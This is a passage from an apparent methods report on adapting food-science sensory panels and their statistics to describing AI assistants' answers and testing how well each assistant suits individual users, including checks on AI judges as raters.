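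A group of untrained users could therefore produce a usable map of assistants, but one person's map from one session is weak evidence of how that person sees them. In their later paper on trained and consumer panels, Ares and Varela add that consumers use a richer vocabulary than trained panelists, but a more ambiguous one that mixes descriptions of a product with how much they like it. This makes untrained users a good source of words for the panel's first list.

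### Automated descriptions of chatbot behaviour

AI researchers have several methods for describing what a chatbot does, and each covers part of the panel procedure. The method closest to a trained panel predates today's assistants. In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) defined 16 behaviours, such as ignoring the user or contradicting an earlier statement, and had people mark whether each one occurred in every chatbot turn of 400 conversations. Evaluators practised each task on three specially written conversations. After each conversation, they saw which of their labels were wrong and why. Only those who made at most one or two mistakes on the third could continue.

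This method, ABC-Eval, produced better agreement between evaluators on most behaviours than 1-to-5 ratings of broad qualities such as engagingness, which supports the food researchers' preference for narrow, defined attributes. But it took a median of 15 minutes per conversation, against about 3 minutes for rating the whole conversation on eight scales. Finch and colleagues took their labels mainly from research on chatbot errors, and the evaluators did not help choose them. The labels record whether a behaviour is present, not how strong it is, so a mildly sympathetic reply counts the same as a gushing one. Some definitions also require a judgement of quality, such as whether the chatbot reacts "appropriately" to someone's emotions.

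Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *VibeCheck*, automated the search for words. Their system works in a loop:

1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reads pairs of answers from two models in batches of five and proposes style differences, each with a description of its low and high ends.
2. Two other AI models judge which answer in each pair is higher on each difference. They see every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie.
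3. The system drops any difference on which the judges barely agree or which hardly separates the two models.
4. It looks for new differences in the pairs whose authors it still can't tell apart.

Using the resulting list, a simple statistical model was right 80 percent of the time about whether Meta's Llama 3 or a competitor had written an answer, compared with 72 percent for a list that GPT-4o had written in advance. Neither list predicted users' votes much more than 60 percent of the time. Dunlap and colleagues also compared the system's findings with those of 200 people who had read answers by humans and by GPT-3.5. The system found most of the same differences but missed that GPT-3.5 sometimes made up facts. Another run can produce a different list, so two research groups may use different vocabularies for the same models. A panel would also reject some of the terms after discussion.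 For example, one scale runs from a professional, straightforward tone to an enthusiastic, friendly one, although an answer can be both professional and friendly.

A newer toolkit keeps the vocabulary fixed. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, since updated with models from 2026, drew up a list of 40 traits, such as "is more polite" or "uses more casual language". An AI annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that shows more of a trait, or neither. To profile a model, the researchers compare its answers to 500 prompts with those of GPT-4o, which serves as a common reference point. They calculate

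strength = κ × relevance

Relevance is the share of pairs in which the annotator picked one answer. Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how consistently the annotator picked the model being profiled, on a scale where 0 means no more often than chance and 1 means every time. A strength near 1 means the model shows the trait more than GPT-4o in almost every pair, and a strength near −1 means the opposite.

As a check, two members of the team labelled ten traits in 101 pairs without seeing the AI's choices. When both thought a trait applied, they chose the same answer 88 percent of the time on average. They agreed less on whether a trait applied, and for politeness their agreement was barely better than chance (κ = 0.09), although kappa also tends to be low when a trait is very rare or very common.

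The researchers repeated the profiles with an annotator from another company, and the ranking of ten models on a typical trait stayed much the same (median correlation 0.83). But the size of a difference between two models could change a lot. GPT-5.1-Chat was barely more casual than GPT-4o according to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (strength 0.03), but far more casual according to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.63). Findeis and colleagues think the two annotators may interpret some traits differently. If so, this is the same problem as with "helpful", except that the raters are AI models. Two human panelists who disagreed this much about "casual" would discuss examples until they agreed on a definition and some reference responses.

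The 2026 vibe-testing study by Itzhak and colleagues, the source of the lists of input and output dimensions, comes closest to collecting words from users. The researchers took reviewers' own criteria and merged near-duplicates, so that "Answer Clarity" and "Clear Output" both became "Clarity". But "clarity" is a word of praise, and the researchers note that people interpret the same criterion differently. Their AI judges' verdicts also combine a description with a guess about what the user would like.

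None of these projects takes a group of people through the whole process of proposing descriptive words, agreeing on references and repeatedly rating intensity. A human panel could write the definitions and references, and an AI annotator could then use them to rate thousands of answers, provided that its ratings matched the panel's on a sample.

### Where text differs from food

Unlike a cookie, an assistant's answer can be true or false. Panelists can judge how certain an answer about housing law sounds, but they can't tell whether the certainty is justified unless they know the subject. AI annotators also have trouble judging correctness. The annotator that Findeis and colleagues used for most of their results picked the same answer as the human labellers 95 percent of the time when comparing length but only 64 percent when comparing factual correctness, where guessing would give 50. Its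 ratings of Arena answers also tended to link correctness with length, structured formatting and confidence. The link may be partly real, but Findeis and colleagues warn that the annotator's biases could exaggerate it. Correctness is therefore best left to a subject expert who checks each answer against sources. The panel should rate only what a reader can observe in the text, such as hedging.

Meaning also depends on context. "Report the fault in writing" may seem cold to the exhausted tenant but normal to a housing adviser. Panelists should always see the user's prompt, and each attribute needs reference responses from several kinds of task. A panel trained only on housing questions might not know what counts as a warm answer to a request for a spreadsheet formula.

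Food researchers can also anchor some attributes to physical standards. A sugar solution of known strength marks a point on the sweetness scale, and Ola and colleagues measured the hardness of their cookies with a machine that pressed a small probe into them. Text has physical measures for length and formatting but none for warmth. A warmth score of 12 means only that an answer seems about as warm as the reference response the panel scored 12, and another panel might have chosen a different reference.

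But food panels do not work like laboratory instruments either. Ares and Varela argue that even trained panelists' ratings depend on the procedure and the context. Stored text has an advantage over food samples because it doesn't spoil and every panel can use an exact copy. In 2025, for example, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena that differed from the one it released. The experimental model later became unavailable, but Findeis and colleagues could still compare the two because Arena had published the model's answers. They found the Arena version far more verbose and enthusiastic. However, people may read a stored response differently over time. A compliment that once seemed effusive may seem ordinary a few years later, so panels should re-rate old references periodically.

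A panelist who recognizes an exact copy of an earlier answer may remember the score they gave it, so copies should be shown days apart and mixed with many other answers.

### Whether trained panelists still read as users do

Training may change how panelists perceive a product, so that they describe something users never experience. The espresso example showed this for bitterness, and Ares and Varela add that preparing the samples can make it worse. Laboratories often pool coffee in a thermos so that every panelist gets the same drink, but pooling destroys the foam that made the two cups taste different to consumers. This is another reason to leave the formatting of an assistant's answers intact.

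Panels also tend to drop attributes on which the products don't differ, even though those attributes may decide whether people like any of them. If P, Q and R all flatter the user equally, rating flattery doesn't help the panel distinguish them, but a user who hates it may reject all three. VibeCheck has the same weakness, because it discards any trait that doesn't separate two models. A panel testing fit should keep such attributes, partly because the next assistant may differ on them.

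The skills panelists learn may not carry over to new products either. Ares and Varela cite research in which trained tasters were no better than consumers at telling unfamiliar samples apart. A panel trained on this year's assistants may need new words and more practice when assistants begin to behave in new ways.

Ares and Varela conclude that consumers can replace trained panels in most situations. Their paper drew six published commentaries, and they welcomed the continuing debate in *Authors' reply to commentaries on Ares and Varela* (2017). But they still recommend trained panels for subtle differences. They also note that consumer descriptions are hard to compare across sessions held at different times, and that developers can use precise intensity ratings to decide what to change. All three points matter for a fit test, because leading assistants can differ subtly, new versions have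 to be compared with earlier ones, and the result should show what would suit the user better.

The panel also doesn't have to experience an answer as users do, because the users report their own liking. Its descriptions only have to explain why one user prefers P and another prefers Q. If they don't, the panel has probably missed something that users notice, and the tester can ask users to describe the answers in their own words or with a check-all-that-apply list.

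The difference between panelists and users may be greater for text than for food, because readers can skip parts of an answer. A panelist rating hedging reads every caveat, while a hurried user may see only the headings and the first line. Panelists could narrow this gap by rating each answer twice, first after a brief, timed look and then after a full reading. If an answer scores 4 for hedging after the brief look and 11 after the full reading, the first score may explain how the tenant reading on a phone reacts, and the second how the housing adviser reacts.

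## Training and checking the panelists

A shared vocabulary helps only if the panelists use it the same way, and at first they usually don't. Food researchers therefore test candidates before accepting them, train those they accept and, ideally, keep checking their scores afterwards.

### Choosing panelists

Sipos and colleagues report a rule of thumb from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that seating 10 panelists at each session requires recruiting 40 candidates and selecting 20. The other 10 fill in for people who are absent or leave. Small companies often can't find that many people. Recruiting is easier for a panel that assesses AI assistants, because its members can read answers at home.

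Candidates for a food panel take tests of colour vision, taste and smell. A panel for assistants needs a test of careful reading instead, and two formats from food research adapt well. In a ranking test, the panel leader makes a series of samples with a known order and asks the candidate to reconstruct it. For hedging, the leader could write five versions of one answer that differ only in how many qualifications they contain. Spearman's rank correlation then compares the candidate's order with the correct one:

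r = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (p × (p² − 1))

Here p is the number of answers, and d is the difference between the rank a candidate gave an answer and its correct rank. A perfect order gives r = 1 and a reversed order gives r = −1. A candidate who swaps two neighbouring answers out of five misplaces each by one rank, so r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

In the triangle test, the candidate gets three samples, two of them the same product, and has to pick the odd one out. With text, anyone can spot two identical copies, so the pair should be two different answers from the same assistant. Someone who guesses has a one in three chance of being right each time and will get eight or more right out of twelve about 2 percent of the time, so eight is a reasonable pass mark.

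Passing these tests shows that a person can notice differences, but it is a poor guide to how they will score answers after training. Researchers often fail to check trained panelists' scoring. Sipos and colleagues cite a 2021 review of trained food panels in which only 20 percent of the papers reported using any tool to measure the panel's performance, though some of the other research teams may have checked without reporting it.

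### Training with feedback

During training, panelists score samples and find out how far their scores were from a target. In *A Comparison of Two Sensory Panels*, Elgaard, Mielby and colleagues (2019) trained two groups of tasters to describe beer. Every attribute of every beer had a target score and an allowed range around it. Immediately after each rating, a screen showed the panelist whether the score was within that range.

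The first group, of eight people, had fixed targets from an earlier expert panel. The second, of nine, used its own average from the previous round of ratings as the next target, which is the usual solution when nobody knows the right score. After nine one-hour sessions, both groups described the five test beers in much the same way and told them apart about equally well, but the second group repeated its own scores more closely. Elgaard and colleagues still recommend fixed targets where they exist, because a panel's own average can change from session to session.

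A first panel for AI assistants has no expert scores to start from, so it will have to calibrate against its own. If the panelists gradually score warmth more generously, the target will rise too, and their scores will still match it. To detect this drift, the leader can mix the stored reference responses into later sessions and check whether the panelists still give them the agreed scores.

In psychological studies reviewed by Elgaard and colleagues, people learned more from seeing the correct answer than from being told "right" or "wrong". When drawing lines of a set length, they improved most when they learned how far off each line was. A panelist who rates an answer 70 for warmth should therefore be told that the target was 50. Immediate feedback mostly worked better than delayed feedback in these studies, but in an earlier comparison of food panels, groups improved about equally whether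 they got feedback on screen or after the session.

ASTM International's *Standard Guide for Communication of Assessor and Panel Performance* (2024) advises against giving panelists immediate feedback during data collection because it can bias the results. The guide also warns panel leaders that a panelist whose scores differ from everyone else's may have something useful to contribute. Suppose nine panelists rate an answer as warm and the tenth gives it a low score because its sympathy sounds sarcastic. The leader should ask the tenth panelist to point to the sarcastic passage before correcting anyone, since users may notice the sarcasm too.

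### Four checks on a panelist

ISO (2012) defines performance as the ability to make valid assessments of an attribute across the products. In practice, panel leaders look at four things:

- Discrimination is the ability to give different scores to products that differ.
- Repeatability is the ability to give the same product similar scores on separate occasions.
- Agreement is the extent to which a panelist finds the same differences between products as the rest of the panel.
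- Scale use covers where on the scale a panelist's scores sit and how widely they spread.

In a made-up example, a panelist rates the warmth of assistants P, Q and R three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. P gets 10, 20 and 30, Q gets 40, 50 and 60, and R gets 70, 80 and 90. Scores typically deviate from their assistant's average by 10 points, which measures the panelist's repeatability. The F-value measures discrimination by dividing the variation between assistants by the variation between repeats, which gives 2,700/100, or 27. If the panelist saw no difference between the assistants, the F-value would be around 1 and would exceed 5 only about one time in twenty.

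Neither figure is enough alone. A panelist who answers 50 every time has perfect repeatability but no discrimination. A panelist whose averages are 35, 50 and 65, half as far apart as those in the example, still has an F-value of 27 if their repeats also vary half as much. This panelist distinguishes the assistants just as well but uses a smaller part of the scale.

ISO's method measures agreement by comparing each panelist's scores with the panel's average. Sipos and colleagues object that this average includes the panelist's own scores, which makes agreement look better than it is. They recommend comparing each panelist with the average of the others. The correction matters most for a small panel, where one person's scores make up a large part of the average.

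### Telling a compressed scale from a disagreement

When a panelist's scores don't match the panel's, the leader needs to know whether that person perceives the answers differently or just uses the scale differently. The Mixed Assessor Model separates the two. It treats each score as a sum:

score = overall mean + panelist effect + product effect + (slope − 1) × centred product mean + disagreement + error

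The panelist effect is how many points higher or lower than the panel someone scores everything. The centred product mean is the panel's average for a product minus its average for all products. The slope is how much the panelist's score rises, on average, when the panel's rises by one point. A slope of 1 matches the panel, a slope below 1 suggests a compressed scale, and a negative slope suggests that the panelist has the scale backwards. Disagreement is any remaining consistent difference, and error is the variation between repeats.

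In this made-up example, two panelists rate the warmth of the three assistants. Each figure is the average of several repeated ratings, so the example leaves out the error term.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel mean | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| Panelist 1 | 35 | 50 | 65 |
| Panelist 2 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Predicted for a slope of 0.5 | 35 | 50 | 65 |
| Panelist 1's disagreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Panelist 2's disagreement | +15 | −30 | +15 |

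The overall mean is 50, and so is each panelist's average, so both panelist effects are zero. The centred product means are −30, 0 and +30. Fitting a straight line through each panelist's scores gives a slope of 0.5 for both. The model therefore predicts a score for P of 50 + 0 − 30 + (0.5 − 1) × (−30) = 35. Panelist 1 gave P that score, but Panelist 2 gave it 50, which leaves a disagreement of +15.

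Panelist 1 ranks the assistants in the same order as the panel but scores them closer together. Panelist 2's scores range from 20 to 80, as the panel's do, and the slope is low only because P and Q are in the wrong order. A leader who looked only at the slope would mistake this for compression. Doubling each score's distance from 50 would make panelist 1's scores match the panel's 20, 50 and 80, but it would change panelist 2's to 50, −10 and 110, two of which are off the scale.

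Panelist 1 needs to practise with the reference responses for the ends of the scale, or the analyst can correct for the difference statistically. Panelist 2 needs to discuss what "warmth" means. Perhaps P ends every answer with a cheerful offer of more help, which this panelist counts as warmth and the others consider formulaic.

When a line is fitted to only three products, one odd score can change the slope a great deal. A panel for assistants can avoid this by treating every answer as a separate product. If P, Q and R each answer twelve tasks, the line is fitted to 36 points instead of three.

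Differences in scale use are common even among trained tasters. In *Taking individual scaling differences into account by analyzing profile data*, Brockhoff, Schlich and Skovgaard (2015) applied a model that accounts for these differences to 8,619 attributes from 369 sets of food-panel data. They found scaling differences in 45.3 percent of the attributes, when chance alone would produce about 5 percent. The conventional analysis doesn't separate these differences from real disagreement, and the extra noise can hide differences between products. The new model found a statistically reliable product difference for 66.1 percent of attributes, compared with 60.3 percent for the conventional one. It also gave wider margins of error in 72.6 percent of cases, so researchers were often less certain how much the products differed.

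Panelists can compress their scores for more than one reason. Peltier, Visalli and Schlich (2016), in *Multiplicative decomposition of the scaling effect in the Mixed Assessor Model*, split each panelist's slope into a general part, which applies to every attribute, and a part specific to one attribute. In 187 data sets, smokers and people over sixty tended to spread their scores less whatever they were rating. The researchers interpret the general part as a scoring habit and the specific part as sensitivity to that attribute. A panelist who bunches the scores for warmth, hedging and detail alike probably uses scales cautiously. One who does so only for warmth may not notice differences in warmth very well, and stretching that person's scores would not recover the differences they missed.

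*The MAM-CAP table* (Peltier, Brockhoff and colleagues, 2014) introduced a summary that shows discrimination, agreement, repeatability and scale use together for each panelist on each attribute. ASTM International publishes a guide to tracking these measures, which panel leaders can use to decide who needs retraining, who should leave the panel and whether to use the data.

Statistical corrections can make a panel look better without improving the evidence. An earlier study compared several ways of removing scaling differences from twelve panelists' scores for 14 cheeses, and judged them by how much they raised the F-value. *Critical evaluation of assessor difference correction approaches in sensory analysis* (Großmann, Westerhuis and colleagues, 2023) tested that reasoning by shuffling the cheese data to remove any real differences between products, then applying the corrections again. Some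 corrections, one method in particular, still raised the F-values. A higher F-value after such a correction may therefore come from the correction itself. It is safer to compare the result with F-values from shuffled data that went through the same correction.

Großmann and colleagues show that the Mixed Assessor Model can overstate the evidence for a product difference when some panelists repeat their scores much more closely than others. *The Mixed Assessor Model and the multiplicative mixed model* (2018) found that it detects product differences better than the conventional analysis when panelists differ in scaling. The model is therefore still worth using, but only after checking each panelist's repeatability. Sipos and colleagues add that removing scaling differences may be wrong for a panel that uses an absolute scale, as in the Spectrum method. Those panelists have trained to give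 a reference response its fixed score, so using too narrow a range of scores is a mistake they should correct.

### AI judges as panelists

Researchers often call an AI judge an LLM judge because a large language model does the scoring. In a test of fit, the judge would act as a panelist and rate attributes such as warmth instead of picking a winner. It should pass the same checks as a human panelist.

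In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) ran the most thorough of these checks, on essay marking. Twelve models each scored 977 Brazilian students' practice exam essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks, and the harshest averaged 189 below. Yet every model's scores correlated similarly with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores a constant difference, so a researcher who looked only at correlations would have missed the largest difference between the models. On a second set of essays, in English, the models' average marks spanned 15 to 33 percent of the score range, while two trained people differed by about 1 percent.

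The sources of variation in the Brazilian scores match the parts of the Mixed Assessor Model fairly closely. Differences between the essays accounted for 57 percent of the variation, and differences in the judges' severity, which correspond to the panelist effect, accounted for 17 percent. Another 14 percent came from particular judges scoring particular essays unusually high or low, and this figure combines differences in slope with disagreement. Variation between repeats made up only 8 percent.

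Sunkavalli estimated severity with a many-facet Rasch model, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) also applies to people and AI judges who rate summaries. That study writes the model as

log(P(next category up) / P(this category)) = quality − rater severity − dimension severity − threshold

A dimension is a quality the raters score, and its severity is high if good marks on it are hard to get. The threshold reflects how hard it is to move up from a given category to the next. A strict rater lowers the odds of a better mark by the same factor for every summary, so the model handles constant severity well, but it has no slope parameter for a rater who compresses the scale. Ariakpomu (2025) applied the same kind of model to food panels' ratings, so researchers in the two fields could compare results directly.

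Some of Sunkavalli's judges compressed the scale. On two of the four sets of English essays, they marked weak essays too generously relative to strong ones. On a third set they did the opposite, and on the fourth they did neither. Subtracting a fixed number of points can't correct an error that changes with the quality of the essay, but it did reduce the typical error on the Brazilian essays, from 191 points to 167 when each judge was calibrated with ten human-marked essays and to 160 with 100. The remaining error was mostly disagreement about individual essays, which rescaling the marks can't correct.

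Repeating the same request doesn't help with this either. A single score was dependable by the usual standard for nine of the twelve judges, and two scores were enough for the other three. Much of the variation between repeats came from a setting that makes the model choose its words partly at random. With that setting at zero, one judge gave identical scores every time, but this doesn't show that it interprets the attribute correctly. A harder test is to reword the definition and see whether the scores change. When Sunkavalli rephrased the marking instructions, the judges' order from lenient to harsh stayed much the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English.

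Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found a starker contrast between consistency and accuracy when two small models from 2024 scored 300 answers three times each. One model gave exactly the same score all three times for 97.3 percent of the answers, and the other for 92.3 percent. The more consistent model's scores had a correlation of only 0.28 with the average of nine human raters, compared with 0.34 for the other model. The human raters agreed almost perfectly with one another, so noise in their scores can't explain the low correlations. The exact figures don't apply to present assistants, because larger judges would probably do better and the answers came from a tiny, very old model.

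Essay marks and quality scores measure how good something is, but a panelist's job is to describe it. The ratings in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) are closer to description. 151 people and three AI judges rated answers from 25 assistants on five traits, including how guarded, bold and verbose they were. No AI judge rated models from its own developer. The AI judges' average ratings of the assistants had a mean correlation of 0.51 with the people's, ranging from 0.25 for deference to 0.63 for guardedness.

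The judges' verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for the human ratings. Contreras takes this as a sign of the judges' known bias towards length. The trait was mainly about disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers, so a judge that relied on length would be rating the wrong thing. But part of the gap may come from noise in the human ratings, whose reliability for this trait was only 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dividing by the square root of the reliability, the standard correction for such noise, raises 0.44 to about 0.79. The human raters had only two practice items, and a trained panel would give a much steadier standard for comparison.

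*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that people agree too little about emotional support for their ratings to anchor a measurement, so it relies mainly on agreement between AI judges from different companies. On a ten-point scale, the noise between repeats by one judge was about 0.1, while the noise between judges was about 1.4. Ten scores from one model therefore can't replace scores from ten different models.

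However, judges can agree because they share a bias. Tiwari's two models correlated at 0.53 with each other, well above either one's correlation with people. Human readers have to remain the standard for a test of fit, because the descriptions are meant to explain what human users like. Readers whose ratings are noisy should be trained.

When Huang and colleagues rewrote their criteria so that judges could count things in the text, disagreement between the strong judges fell by 85 percent, but a weak judge hardly improved. Countable features could also improve the panel's definitions, up to a point. For example, a judge can count sentences that mention the reader's feelings, but three stock phrases of sympathy may seem colder than one that fits the situation.

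A panel leader who wants to add an AI judge could proceed as follows:

1. Give the judge the panel's definitions and reference responses, and ask for one attribute at a time. In Sunkavalli's test, separate requests roughly halved halo, the tendency for a general impression to affect every score.
2. Have it score answers that the human panel has already rated and that do not appear in its instructions.
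3. Calculate its severity, slope and disagreement for each attribute, and repeat the test with reworded definitions.
4. Use it only for the attributes on which it matches the panel about as well as a good panelist does.
5. Fix the version, and score a stored set of answers again whenever the version changes.

The last step matters because an update to the scoring model can change the scores as much as a real change in the product would. When Sunkavalli moved from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, the average mark for the same essays fell by 133 points. Rescoring 20 stored essays was enough to reliably detect four of the five version changes in the study. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

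### Why users' liking should stay uncalibrated

All of this training pushes panelists towards agreement, which makes sense when they are describing the same text. Training users this way would erase the differences between them that a test of fit is meant to measure. ASTM International's guide to feedback excludes consumer panels, and Lawless calls independent judgment a guiding principle of sensory testing.

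If a panel leader treated the housing adviser and the tenant from the earlier example as panelists, their opposite rankings of P and Q would look like a serious failure to agree. The leader might show them the average score of 5.5 for each assistant and ask them to reconsider. After a few sessions, they might both give each assistant 5.5. They would then agree perfectly, but nobody could tell from the scores that the adviser is better off with P and the tenant with Q.

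The disagreement term in the Mixed Assessor Model is a problem to investigate in a trained panelist, but in data on users' liking it is part of the interaction that defines fit. The model can't estimate a slope for these two readers because both assistants have the same average, so there is no common ranking to compress or stretch. Removing users who disagree with the majority would delete the minority tastes that a leaderboard already hides.

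A tester can explain the rating form but should not show users anyone else's ratings or suggest a correct rating. The only fair check on a user's liking ratings is how the same user rates the same answers on another day.

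## Checking that one person's preferences repeat

A tester needs to know whether each user's preferences are consistent, though users should not be trained to agree with one another. Food researchers use two controls to check consistency. In an identical pair, a person compares two copies of the same sample, presented as if they were different. This shows how often the person reports a preference between samples that are the same. In a repeat, the person judges an earlier comparison again without seeing their first answer, which shows whether they make the same choice.

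A test needs both pairs of identical answers and repeated pairs of different answers, because a person can fail one check and pass the other. Someone who dislikes saying "no preference" will choose between identical copies, but may still make the same choice each time they see the same two different answers. A person who skims may notice that two copies are the same, yet choose between different answers almost at random.

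### Preferences between identical samples

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave more than 2,000 people pairs of supposedly identical samples, which were potato chips in the main experiments. When the answer sheet offered a single "no preference" option, only about 30 percent chose it, whether it came first, second or third. The other 70 percent reported a false preference, meaning a preference between two samples that did not differ.

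This figure varied greatly with how the question was asked. When the sheet offered two or three "no preference" options, up to about 60 percent of people chose one of them. The share also rose when the researchers inferred preferences from liking scores, though they saw logical objections to this method. Korean consumers reported no preference less often than Americans, both when the sheet had one "no preference" option and on the liking scale. With two options, the difference was statistically reliable only for Koreans who answered anonymously.

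Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, repeated the exercise with chips, orange juice and cookies, and again a majority reported false preferences. Liking scales produced slightly fewer false preferences than a direct question did. A six-point scale produced the fewest, but only because equal scores are more likely on a scale with fewer categories. Kim and colleagues attributed false preferences to the hidden demands of the test. Someone given two samples and asked which is better will reasonably assume that they differ.

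A tester therefore can't use the 30 percent figure for AI assistants, because it depends on the wording and the people as well as the product. Votes on Arena can't replace it either. According to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), the median share of ties between two models was 11.4 percent, and 21.1 percent for closely matched models. Voters picked a winner about four times out of five even when the models were nearly level, but they were reading different answers, so many of those preferences may have been real.

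### Identicality norms

If people with no preference often report one anyway, researchers should judge a real comparison against how people respond to identical samples. Daniel and John Ennis suggested in 2012 that researchers measure these responses for each kind of product, and called the resulting proportions an identicality norm. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) gives a related reason for collecting such data. In its simulations, counting each "no preference" answer as half a vote for each product made products look closer together than they were. An analyst can correct this by modelling how often people say "no preference" when the samples are identical, which requires data from identical pairs.

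A norm can even reveal opposite tastes among people who have each answered only once. In a constructed example, the norm is 35 percent for the first sample, 35 percent for the second and 30 percent for neither. A hundred users then compare assistants P and Q, and 45 choose P, 45 choose Q and 10 have no preference. If the users were indifferent, about 30 would have said "no preference". Only 10 did, which suggests that many users do have a preference and that these preferences are evenly divided between P and Q.

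The same norm can test one user's choices. In another constructed example, a user compares P and Q on 20 tasks, picks P 12 times and Q 5 times, and has no preference 3 times. A user with no real preference would be expected to give counts of 7, 7 and 6. The chi-square statistic measures how far the actual counts are from those:

χ² = (12 − 7)²/7 + (5 − 7)²/7 + (3 − 6)²/6 = 3.57 + 0.57 + 1.50 = 5.64

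There are two degrees of freedom because the three counts must total 20, so any two determine the third. A user with no preference would produce counts at least this unusual about 6 percent of the time. That just misses the usual 5 percent standard, so the preference is not firmly established, even though P won more than twice as often as Q.

The evidence for P is even weaker than this suggests, because only 3.50 of the 5.64 comes from the difference between P's wins and Q's. The other 2.14 comes from the user saying "no preference" less often than the norm, which doesn't favour either assistant. The user could settle the matter by judging more tasks. If the proportions stayed the same over 40 tasks, the statistic would double to 11.3, which would happen by chance less than once in 200 tests.

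This calculation treats the norm as exact. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) showed that the test first proposed for comparing results with a norm produces too many false positives unless the norm comes from a very large sample. The paper compared five tests and found two that work well with ordinary sample sizes.

Suppose the norm of 35/35/30 in the example came from 20 identical pairs, on which the user gave counts of 7, 7 and 6. An ordinary chi-square comparison of the two sets of 20 answers, which allows for chance in both, gives 2.65 instead of 5.64. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 27 percent of the time. If the norm came from 1,000 pairs, the figure would be back to about 6 percent. A single user can't judge 1,000 identical pairs, so a precise norm has to come from many people, who may be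 more or less willing than this user to say "no preference".

### Adapting the controls to AI answers

Identical pairs work in food research because nobody can be sure that two chips are the same, whereas readers can tell when two texts are identical. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, included such pairs in a study of how much AI models' answers resemble one another. Eight people rated the similarity of pairs of AI answers on a five-point scale, first overall and then, a day later, separately for meaning and form. Each person's set included two identical pairs. Of the 48 ratings of these pairs, 46 were the maximum of 5 and two were 4.

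Copies like these therefore help check that a user is paying attention, but they don't show how often the user invents a preference between assistants. A better control, as in the triangle test for panelists, is a pair of different responses from the same assistant to the same prompt, here labelled as if they came from two assistants. The user may prefer one of the texts, but that can't be a preference for one assistant over the other. If the tester assigns the labels at random, the answers show what a comparison of P and Q would look like if the choice of assistant made no difference. The tester has already collected several responses per prompt, so this control needs no new ones.

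Repeats need less adapting, because the tester can show exactly the same texts again. Swapping their positions the second time is important, because a user who always picks the left-hand answer would choose the same text again if the positions stayed the same, but the other text if they were swapped.

Qiu and colleagues showed each person three pairs of answers a second time, with the positions swapped and at least 12 other items in between. People gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating moved by more than one point. Between different people, ratings for meaning were within one point of each other in only 81.5 percent of comparisons. A measure of fit depends on this pattern, in which people differ from one another but each person's ratings are steady. However, people were rating how alike two answers were, which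 is probably easier to do consistently than judging which one is better.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 15 to 20 items per person, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. They suggest that repeats make up 5 to 8 percent of the work, which suits paid raters who judge hundreds of items. At that rate, a user who judges 24 comparisons would get only one or two repeats, so a test of fit has to repeat a much larger share.

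A user could judge 24 comparisons in one session and 20 of them again a week later, along with a few pairs of answers from the same assistant. A user who chose at random between two answers would match 16 or more of the 20 original choices less than 1 percent of the time. Twenty repeats are too few for finer distinctions, since a user whose true match rate is 80 percent could easily score from about 60 to 95 percent. Repeats leave less time for new tasks, but without them the tester can't tell a user with mixed preferences from one who is guessing.

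### How often people repeat their choices

The most direct evidence on preferences between AI answers comes from a small part of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026). Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. The same model wrote both answers, but it had access to personal information about the participant for only one of them. Participants could rate either answer as slightly or much better, or the two as about the same. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

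Participants preferred the same answer both times in 51 of the 75 cases, or 68.0 percent. The rate was 73.9 percent when they had first called an answer much better and 58.6 percent when they had called it slightly better. Stronger preferences would be expected to repeat more often, but with so few comparisons the gap could be chance. The researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences, so people might repeat their choices less often on more typical pairs.

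A rate of 68 percent may sound close to guessing, but it is compatible with a fairly clear preference. Suppose a person picks their usual favourite with probability q, independently each time, and never answers "about the same". The chance of making the same choice twice is

q² + (1 − q)²

If q is 0.8, this comes to 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so someone who picks their favourite four times out of five will repeat only about two-thirds of their choices. Participants could also answer "about the same" the second time, so some of the 24 failures may not have been reversals.

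In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), 200 people answered the same questions two weeks apart. They repeated their answers to 80 percent of items from a general social survey and 58 percent of personality items, and their choices in 53 percent of economic games. Yet their scores on whole personality traits, which combine several items, correlated at 0.88 between the two occasions. The pattern across many answers can be stable even when single answers change, and the same should apply to a user's choices between assistants.

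In *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, Lam, King and colleagues (2015) had 100 people compare fruit drinks with 7 or 8 percent sugar, and chips with full or reduced salt, using three forms of preference test. Some people chose consistently within one form of test but not across the different forms. Lam and colleagues took this as a reason to rely on results from the whole group when differences are small. A test of how well an assistant suits one person can't rely on group results, but it can combine many comparisons from that person.

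Simulated users can't supply the missing repeats, because they would make almost any preference look stable. When AI simulations of the people in the two-week test were run twice, they gave the same answer to about 95 percent of the survey items, far more often than the people themselves did.

### The reanalysis of PRISM and PluriHarms

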